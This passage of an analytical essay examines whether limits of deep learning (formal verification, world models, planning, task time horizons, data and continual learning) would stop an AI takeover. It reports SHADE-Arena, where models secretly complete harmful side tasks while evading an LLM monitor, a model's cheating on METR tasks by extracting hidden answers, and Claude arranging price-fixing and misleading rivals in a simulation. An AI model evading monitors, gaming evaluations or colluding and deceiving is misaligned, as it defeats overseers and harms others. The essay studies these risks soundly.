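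Others object that nobody understands the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the full written version runs to about 60,000 pages. (The figure of 250,000 pages that Marcus repeated was Alpöge's joke.) *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that a proof should give people insight they can share. This is a serious complaint about mathematics, but it gives no reassurance about takeover, because a system can use a working method even if people can't follow it.

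### Where there is no proof checker

If Marcus is right that the recent success depends on formal verification, models should do much worse in fields that have no tool like Lean. Results from autumn 2026 only partly support this prediction.

In theoretical physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of these were first marked wrong, until the model's work revealed errors in the human solutions. No program certifies physics calculations the way Lean certifies proofs, so this kind of success cannot require formal checking. However, the questions were well defined and had definite answers, much like the problems used in reinforcement learning.

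Old ciphers are further from mathematics. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them in about a month. These ciphers have no formal verifier either, but they have a good informal one, because a wrong solution nearly always produces gibberish instead of a letter that makes sense.

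Checking a protein design is slower and more expensive, because somebody has to make the protein and test it. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on its general-purpose model's designs, with some help from specialised models, showed evidence of binding to all five of the targets it tried. About 11 per cent of the designs worked, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). That success rate is low but useful in a laboratory, where researchers can test many designs. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of working, a batch of 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one that works.

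So all three fields have a check, though it need not be formal, quick or cheap. The evidence is less impressive where success is hard even to define. None of the models Hong tried on real research work met the standard for an employee. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

The strong version of the critics' claim, that deep learning only matches patterns and can never combine what it has learned in new ways, is no longer tenable. A narrower version has survived. LLMs handle new problems much more reliably when they have practised that kind of problem in training, or when they can tell whether an attempt has worked. Without either, they may fail at tasks people find easy, as the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Nobody has shown that this weakness is fundamental, but it has persisted through several generations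 of models.

This version gives little reassurance about hacking, because it is clear whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded. Developers can build practice networks, let a model attack them thousands of times and reward the attacks that succeed. Much AI research can be scored automatically too. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI itself.

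Other parts of a takeover would be harder to practise. An intruder who gets into a network may not find out for months whether the defenders have noticed. A plan to gain power over a country could take years, depend on how millions of people react and allow no second attempt. The surviving version of the claim therefore applies mostly to long-range strategy, where a system would have to predict the results of actions it could not try first.

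## World models and planning

The argument from limits depends more on strategizing, or planning towards distant goals despite intelligent opponents, than on any other ability. Baum includes in strategizing a system's awareness of its own abilities and those of others. LeCun argues that LLMs will never be good at strategizing because planning requires a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of an event or action.

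### LeCun's case against learning from text

LeCun set out the argument in a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A planner can apply the model repeatedly, predicting the result of each action from the predicted result of the one before. The planner compares several imagined sequences of actions and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal. People do this when they work out how to turn a sofa to get it through a doorway. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous.

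Yann LeCun thinks LLMs lack world models because text contains limited information about the world. One of his arguments compares the amount of data that children and LLMs receive. By his usual figures, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 115 trillion bytes in total. That is similar to the amount of text used to train a large LLM, which a person reading eight hours a day would need more than 400,000 years to read.

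This comparison counts bytes, which are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. People born blind also understand the physical world well. The leading models now train on images as well as text.

LeCun's other argument is that text leaves out what everybody already knows. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text-trained model, however powerful, would learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because nobody writes this down. Chatbots were soon answering questions about this example correctly. Text evidently contains more everyday physics than he expected, although describing what will happen to a cup is easier than moving one without spilling it.

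Some other researchers share his frustration. In his eighth year of studying LLMs, the computer scientist Louis Castricato began to feel that he was reaching a dead end, according to the Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

### Joint-embedding prediction

One way to learn a world model is to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. LeCun objects that most of the detail is both unpredictable and irrelevant. A driver needs to know that the car ahead will brake, not how each leaf on the trees will flutter. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the future instead of a picture of it. In a version that includes actions, training works as follows:

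1. A network called the encoder turns what the system sees now, x, into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. An encoder does the same for what the system sees a moment later, y.
3. Another network, the predictor P, receives E(x) and the action taken in between, a, and estimates E(y).
4. The training program adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and E(y).

$$\text{error}=\lVert P(E(x),a)-E(y)\rVert$$

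The encoder can omit the leaves, because including them would make E(y) harder to predict. But it could also omit everything. If it produced the same numbers for every scene, the error would be zero, but the numbers would contain no information about the scene. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to compute E(y) with a second copy of the encoder that changes only slowly. Another is to add a penalty that forces the encoder to give different scenes different numbers.

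To plan, the system encodes a picture of its goal and uses the predictor to try out many sequences of actions. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

The best-known demonstration comes from Meta, where LeCun then worked. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and then on just 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It controlled arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a rival that generated video. However, the researchers had to divide the task into stages and provide pictures of the intermediate ones. The network planned only how to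 move the arm over a few seconds.

AMI Labs has shown less so far. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May gave JEPA theoretical support but found that current models are brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine with partners.

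Even if LeCun is right about world models, building them may not require methods very different from current ones. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, and so is World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a competing world model trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes. Unlike JEPA, Atlas generates images, and its developers say it keeps improving as they add computing power, just as LLMs have.

### The models inside sequence predictors

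LeCun's claim also assumes that a network trained to predict sequences does not form a world model by itself. An early test used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip trapped lines of the opponent's discs to their own colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", from 20 million randomly generated games. They gave it no rules and no description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was illegal.

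To find out whether the network did this by memorising which moves tend to follow which, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe misread about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when it read an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity to represent a disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. This is strong evidence that the network used an internal board to predict moves. Neel Nanda, another researcher, later found that the network recorded discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white.

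Language models contain similar structures. Llama 2, an LLM that Meta trained on text, learned a rough map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave it place names and could read approximate latitudes and longitudes from its internal activity.

These maps can be wrong. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its answers implied, they found streets that do not exist, some running over others. A correct map would have let the model route around closed streets, but Vafa told MIT News that closing just 1 per cent of the streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

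In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them very accurately without learning what causes them. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces between bodies, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity instead of Newton's.

These were small networks trained for one purpose, and their faults may not carry over to an LLM trained on text about both Manhattan and Newton. In the taxi study, networks trained on random journeys formed better maps than networks trained on efficient ones, probably because their data included more wrong turns. If so, reinforcement learning, which gives agents practice that includes mistakes and detours, should help fill some of the gaps. The evidence contradicts the claim that sequence predictors have no world models, but it supports a worry about relying on them when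 conditions change.

### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati and Karthik Valmeekam, computer scientists at Arizona State University, test planning directly. In their best-known problems, the solver must turn one arrangement of stacked coloured blocks into another by moving one block at a time, and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. A program checks whether the plan works. Of 50 people who tried one such problem, 39 found a valid plan.

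In 2023, GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of a set of block-stacking problems. The researchers then disguised the problems by replacing words, such as "pick up" with "attack" and "unstack" with "feast", while keeping the rules the same. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it ignores what words mean. GPT-4 solved less than 5 per cent of the disguised problems, so most of its success probably came from familiarity with text about blocks.

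Models trained to reason did far better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones. On ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, its score fell to 24 per cent. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave three reasoning models harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a respected planning program. All three models did worse when the names were disguised, but by less than earlier models had.

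The disguised version is a good test of whether a model is planning or remembering, but people also plan better when they know what the words mean. Most people fail a well-known logic puzzle when its rule is about letters and numbers. When Griggs and Cox (1982) rephrased it as a rule about the legal drinking age, nearly three-quarters of their subjects got it right.

Kambhampati still holds that LLMs cannot plan by themselves. He recommends having an LLM suggest plans and a separate program check them and report any errors back to the LLM. This works only where such a program exists, as it does for block-stacking problems and much software.

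Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which seemed unlikely given GPT-4's failures at planning sentences. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's model on problems it had to answer without a chain of thought. The model succeeded about half the time on problems that most likely take people 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. An earlier forecast based on the same tests was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

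### How long a task can be

METR tests models on tasks that take longer than block puzzles, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take skilled people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a single long task have to depend on one another. In a long debugging job, for instance, each repair reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

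| Date | Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (plausible range 5.3 to 66) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | From 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts |
| November 2026 | Best models, including GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

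When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown from 50 minutes in March 2025 to six hours by November 2026. It is actually about 40 hours. Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of 2026 and had put 40 hours near the top of the likely range.

The latest values are much less precise than the early ones. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* collection that take people eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five. In March, METR (2026) estimated in a note on its modelling assumptions that correcting errors in task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, and could not rule out 60 per cent. Cutting a 40-hour horizon by 60 per cent would still leave 16 hours. The November tests include longer tasks, but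 Faisal notes that most of the human times are estimates.

Cheating makes time-horizon estimates more uncertain. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports more detected cheating by that model than by any other public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives time horizons of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

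Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been less impressive than it looked, but this does not explain the later growth.

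A 50 per cent success rate would also be too low for most plans that allow no second attempt. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 50 per cent of the time at tasks of nearly five hours, but 80 per cent of the time only at tasks of 27 minutes or less.

The most important caveat is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions, can be scored by a program, and require no knowledge of a particular company or its history. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the horizon for tasks that employees actually gave the models was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The chart-based estimates were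 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Naam's comparison is rough because it converts scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, and because some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Still, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

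### Acting in a changing world

The rules of a block puzzle and the instructions for most of METR's tasks stay the same while the solver thinks, but a delivery driver has to plan for traffic that changes on the way. An agent can handle some changes by checking the result of each action before choosing the next, which reduces how far ahead it needs to predict. V-JEPA 2 does this by replanning after every movement. The method fails when an early mistake is irreversible or its effects take months to appear.

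LeCun said at Brown that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", a claim that experiments with robots can test directly. In the Tufts robotics experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, the best model without a planner did poorly but was not completely helpless. It solved about a third of the three-block puzzles and none of the four-block ones.

### Planning against opponents

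Traffic and opponents are both unpredictable, but opponents are harder to plan for because they respond to what they expect the planner to do. If a guard checks the front door on nine nights out of ten, a burglar should use the back. A guard who expects this will move, so the burglar has to predict what the guard will expect. A takeover that people resisted would require this kind of planning, on a large scale and for a long time.

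Deep learning can plan with a learned world model in board games. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength. It planned with a world model it had learned, rather than with rules that people had programmed. Like JEPA, this model predicted only what was needed to choose a move, and MuZero used it to search through possible continuations. Deep learning has therefore already met LeCun's requirement, though only where both players can see the whole board, the rules never change and a computer can play millions of practice games.

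This kind of practice transfers less well to dealings with people. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent entirely through self-play for Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayal. The agent was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game it developed conventions that agents trained on human games did not share, and it did badly among them. Meta's Cicero, the combined system that Baum discusses, solved this by also learning from human games. Over 40 online games in 2022, it finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. A separate planning program chose Cicero's moves, so its success is weak evidence about what an LLM can do alone.

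More recent tests leave the strategy to the language model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has LLMs run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. In early 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to fix prices and sent them to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself. This took some understanding of its rivals' goals and what information they had. But the rivals were also LLMs, and may have been easier to fool than experienced traders.

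*SHADE-Arena* (2025), by Kutasov and colleagues, more closely resembles the contest between an AI system and its overseers. Each model had to do an ordinary task and secretly complete a harmful one while another LLM watched for suspicious behaviour. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 27 per cent of the time. Its time horizon was about 50 minutes, so its score is weak evidence about models that can finish a week's work. Monitoring was also limited to a single LLM, which could not call in colleagues, change the passwords or switch the agent off.

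No published test has an LLM pursue a plan for months against alert people with those options. Success at long software tasks cannot substitute for such a test, because software does not change its behaviour to defeat the programmer. Training an LLM for such a contest would also be difficult. Developers can cheaply let copies of a model compete with one another, but the Diplomacy results suggest that the copies would learn to beat each other more readily than to beat people. LLMs do have an advantage over the self-taught Diplomacy player, because they begin by learning from an enormous record of how people bargain, deceive and fight.

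## Data, cost and learning after training

Nobody can rehearse a takeover thousands of times, so a system that attempted one would have to learn from very little experience. Critics say deep learning is bad at this because networks need far more examples than people do. They add that companies may run out of the data and money to supply those examples, and that an LLM cannot learn on the job as an employee does, because its weights stay fixed after training. These criticisms contain a good deal of truth, but a limit that only makes a takeover attempt slower or more expensive is much less reassuring than one that prevents it.

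### How much a model reads

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to train language models on about that much text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who counts words seen as well as heard, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts such figures into years by assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day and that a token is roughly a word.

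| Amount of text | Tokens | Years of listening |
|---|---|---|
| The BabyLM limit | 100 million | About 9 |
| Training text of GPT-2 (2019) | About 8 billion | About 730 |
| Training text of Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | About 9 trillion | About 820,000 |
| A training set of 100 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | About 9 million |

Children also get better at learning as they grow. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children. The model assumes that the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands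 of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ was about 1. This is a more precise criticism than the raw word count, though commercial models are far larger and may differ.

Defenders of deep learning reply that such comparisons leave out most of a child's training. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and pre-training may do the same for a network that starts with random weights. But the human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have supplied anything like the contents of trillions of words. It may instead have supplied a better way of learning. And if pre-training only made up for evolution, a pre-trained model should learn as quickly as an adult. Yet a programmer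 can learn a new programming language from one good textbook, while developers usually need many more examples than that to add a skill to a model's weights.

Another reply is that children see, touch and act as well as listen. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) suggests that vision may play a large part in learning language. *Baby Scale* (2026) offers some support, since models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but less well on meaning and knowledge of the world, which children can also learn by looking and doing. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts that richer senses explain the gap between children and models. Gwern adds that children's ability to choose what they explore could in theory explain the whole gap, but notes that they will watch the same video hundreds of times and seem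 to explore a new game largely at random.

Models learn much faster within a single conversation than during training. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a few examples of a new pattern are often enough for a model to apply it about as efficiently as a person would. Most of the inefficiency comes from the slow process of changing the weights.

Developers pay for training a skill once, and every copy of the model then has it. A model that needed a million practice break-ins to learn hacking would be no worse at it afterwards than one that needed only a few. Needing many examples, which researchers call poor sample efficiency, matters more where practice is scarce. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls a task "grindable" if thousands of agents can attempt it in identical simulated conditions. He thinks models have learned to use websites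 more slowly than to write code partly because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build replicas of websites, but not of an election. Poor sample efficiency would therefore only make a takeover that depended on hacking more expensive to prepare, but it could stop one that depended on political skills a model could learn only by practising them.

### What scaling laws predict

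Supporters of the scaling hypothesis expect more data and computing power to make up for slow learning. They rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, its data or the computing power they use to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error, L, falls roughly as computing power, C, raised to the power −0.05:

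$$L\propto C^{-0.05}$$

To halve the error, a developer must multiply C by 2²⁰, or about a million, because (2²⁰)^−0.05 = ½. Patel (2025) reported that computing power for the leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and expected shortages of chips, electricity and money to end that growth by about 2030. At fourfold growth a year, a millionfold increase would take ten years, and five years would reduce the error by only about 29 per cent.

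These figures make scaling look almost hopeless, but some of the error is impossible to remove. In the sentence about Maria's kettle, the guest could have wanted coffee, and no amount of training would make the writer's choice certain. A fuller version of the law, which Frank also uses, separates this part:

$$L=E+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the unavoidable error, D is the amount of data, and researchers estimate B and β from experiments. If L is 2.0 and E is 1.7, only 0.3 can be removed. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published estimates in 2022 that imply halving this removable part takes about 12 times the data and 8 times as many weights, or roughly 90 times the computing power. That is much less than the factor of a million, and it is closer to how much a model still has to learn because it leaves out the unavoidable error.

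Neither number measures ability. Suppose a model gets every token of a 1,000-token proof right except one difficult token, and training raises that token's probability from 10 to 90 per cent. The average error falls by only about 0.002, but the model finds the proof nine times as often. Ability can also improve more slowly than prediction. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes a small model whose error fell from about 11 to 3.9 after training on about 300 billion tokens. The model's score on a grammar test, where guessing gets about half the answers right, rose only to 74 per cent.

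Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further because it rewards success at a task instead of accurate prediction. A scaling law for text prediction therefore cannot show where reasoning models will stop improving, though it does show that scaling pre-training alone is an expensive way to make progress.

### Forecasts of a shortage

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. In a 2023 essay, Fods12 used a similar estimate and predicted that the shortage would slow progress. Training sets still grew, from 300 billion words for GPT-3, according to Fods12, to trillions by Patel's estimate. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues moved their projection to between 2026 and 2032. New human text may well be running short on roughly that schedule, but progress has not slowed as Fods12 expected, because developers found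 other things to train on.

One of these is synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a program, often another model. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, and his former student Khurram Javed call it "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from the world. Another danger is that models can degrade by learning from their own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeatedly training models on such output, without selecting which of it to use, makes them lose the rarer parts of the original data. In mathematics and programming, a verifier reduces this danger by rejecting wrong answers before the model learns from them.

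Reinforcement learning produces its own data, since every attempt at a problem shows something about what works. But somebody has to supply the problems. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, for example to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. The cost of these environments has partly replaced the shortage of text as a constraint. Patel points out that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, general intelligence is not close. The need for so much preparation is good evidence that models learn less flexibly than people, but a model with enough preparation could still be dangerous.

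Fods12 also forecast training costs. The essay's table gave $1 billion for a model in 2025 and $10 billion for one in 2027. Fods12 expected that soon after that, costs in the tens of billions would make further growth in model size infeasible even for the largest companies and governments. For comparison, Apple was spending about $30 billion a year on research and development, and Microsoft about $25 billion.

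Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so the figures for particular years are hard to check. The judgement about what companies could afford looks wrong, because existing research budgets were a poor guide to what investors would pay for. In the interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), the chip analyst forecasts that total capital spending on AI will exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. That total includes equipment for serving customers as well as for training, but a $50 billion training run would be only half a per cent of it.

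Limits on data and money could prevent a takeover if they made models level off before becoming capable of one, as Baum's curve allows. Otherwise they would only delay it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument about AI rapidly improving AI. It predicts that AI will match people at AI research first and master thousands of other fields later, as it learns from data specific to each. This order is plausible because AI research produces much of its own data inside the data centre, whereas hospitals and armies share their records less readily.

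Cost does limit one kind of intelligence amplification. If training a much better successor required equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, a rogue system could hardly do it in secret. It could still copy itself or improve its own software, which Baum also counts as amplification. In a gradual takeover, secrecy would be unnecessary because companies would buy the equipment themselves.

### The case that LLMs cannot learn on the job

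In June 2025, Patel called LLMs' lack of continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn during use, "a huge huge problem". He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good at the work by noticing many small things for themselves. An LLM would start to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but it would lose everything it had learned when the session ended.

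Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from those instructions alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions were. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person.

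Sutton raised a more fundamental objection in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said that LLMs learn what a person did in a situation, whereas animals learn what happens when they act. A squirrel tries something, sees the result and adjusts. An LLM may predict how a user will reply, but if the reply is different, the model does not change. Sutton also said that LLMs have no goal, because predicting a token does not affect the world, and that without a goal there is no right answer to learn from.

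Patel objected that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. His description fits pre-training well but agents less well, because in reinforcement learning they act, the software around them responds, and the training program rewards results. Once developers release an agent, however, its weights normally stop changing, so Sutton's criticism applies again.

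Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. His argument therefore supports the claim that current LLMs are limited, but it undermines the premise that no other system will soon have the abilities they lack.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that models and people differ only in degree. He says people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as models do in reinforcement learning. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He expects developers to compensate with more practice environments and computing power, and thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If he is right, AI does not need human-like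 learning to automate AI research, the ability that matters most to a fast takeover.

### Long contexts, notes and retraining

Developers have three main substitutes for lasting learning. The simplest is to keep more text in the context, the material a model can take in at one time. A 128,000-token context holds about as much text as a 300-page book. If new employees need six months to become useful, Patel asks, why not put those six months into the context?

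Memory is one obstacle. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, because it stores keys and values for the token in every layer. A million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. The weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of training text, about 35 million times less than the context does. This helps explain why a model can use details from a conversation so precisely, and why it cannot keep every conversation in this form. Better designs can compress the context, but models also tend to perform worse when it is very long.

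Written notes take much less space. A coding agent can summarise a session and begin the next one with the summary. But Patel found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement after summarising, because the summary left out the reason for it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that compressing the context made models more efficient without making them much better at learning new tasks.

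Newer models can nonetheless learn a lot from practice. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou, Epoch AI) describes a test in which models play a board game ten times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Since the weights of commercial models do not normally change during use, these models presumably improved by carrying information from one game to the next. Board games suit this method because a player can write down most of the useful lessons. The result still counts against the claim that a model with fixed weights cannot benefit from experience.

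The third substitute is to retrain the model often. The programming tool Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. It receives more than 400 million requests a day, which is enough data for slow learning to work, but every user gets the same model. Nobody generates enough data in one job to train a model this way for that job alone.

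### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Changing a model's weights can also erase what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Many different answers depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that improves one answer may spoil others. Earlier work cited in *CLaaS* (2026) found that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by teaching 20 invented facts, one after another, to a model with four billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested the model on the first 19 facts, including with questions that required applying them. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46 per cent when they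 had used 24 varied examples for each fact.

How much the model forgot depended on how the later facts were taught. In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. It correctly answered 8 or 9 per cent of questions about the first fact if the later ten came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 per cent if they came as varied examples, whichever way it had learned the first fact. Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to use knowledge the model still had. For facts on which it now failed every question, the model typically kept about 69 per cent of the increase in probability that it had given to the statement itself when it learned the fact.

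These results suggest that forgetting depends heavily on the training method, which makes it an ordinary engineering problem. But forgetting half of 19 simple facts would be unacceptable in an employee. Putting a fact in the prompt worked far better, with about 91 per cent of answers at least roughly right.

Patel's preferred solution is self-distillation, which tries to transfer what a model learned in a session to its weights:

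1. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the full context from a long session. Another, the student, does not.
2. The student attempts a task.
3. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities with those the teacher would have given.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer.

This gives the student feedback on every token and needs no verifier. O'Neill and colleagues tested the idea by giving the teacher a single fact as extra context. The student retained 27 to 31 per cent of earlier facts when it learned from its own attempts, and 13 per cent when it learned from answers the teacher wrote. Both methods did worse than direct training on varied examples.

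*CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable adjustments to the network's internal activity. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and each task also has a private one that later tasks cannot overwrite. The method reduced forgetting more than strong alternatives did on several tests. The evidence so far shows that catastrophic forgetting can be reduced, but not that it can be eliminated, although Sutton calls it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital.

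Patel also suggests that models could "dream" by building simulations of their work and practising in them. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, does something similar. It plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one, and would probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar game if both had two hours to practise. This uses computing power to make up for scarce experience, but an Atari game is much easier to simulate than a company.

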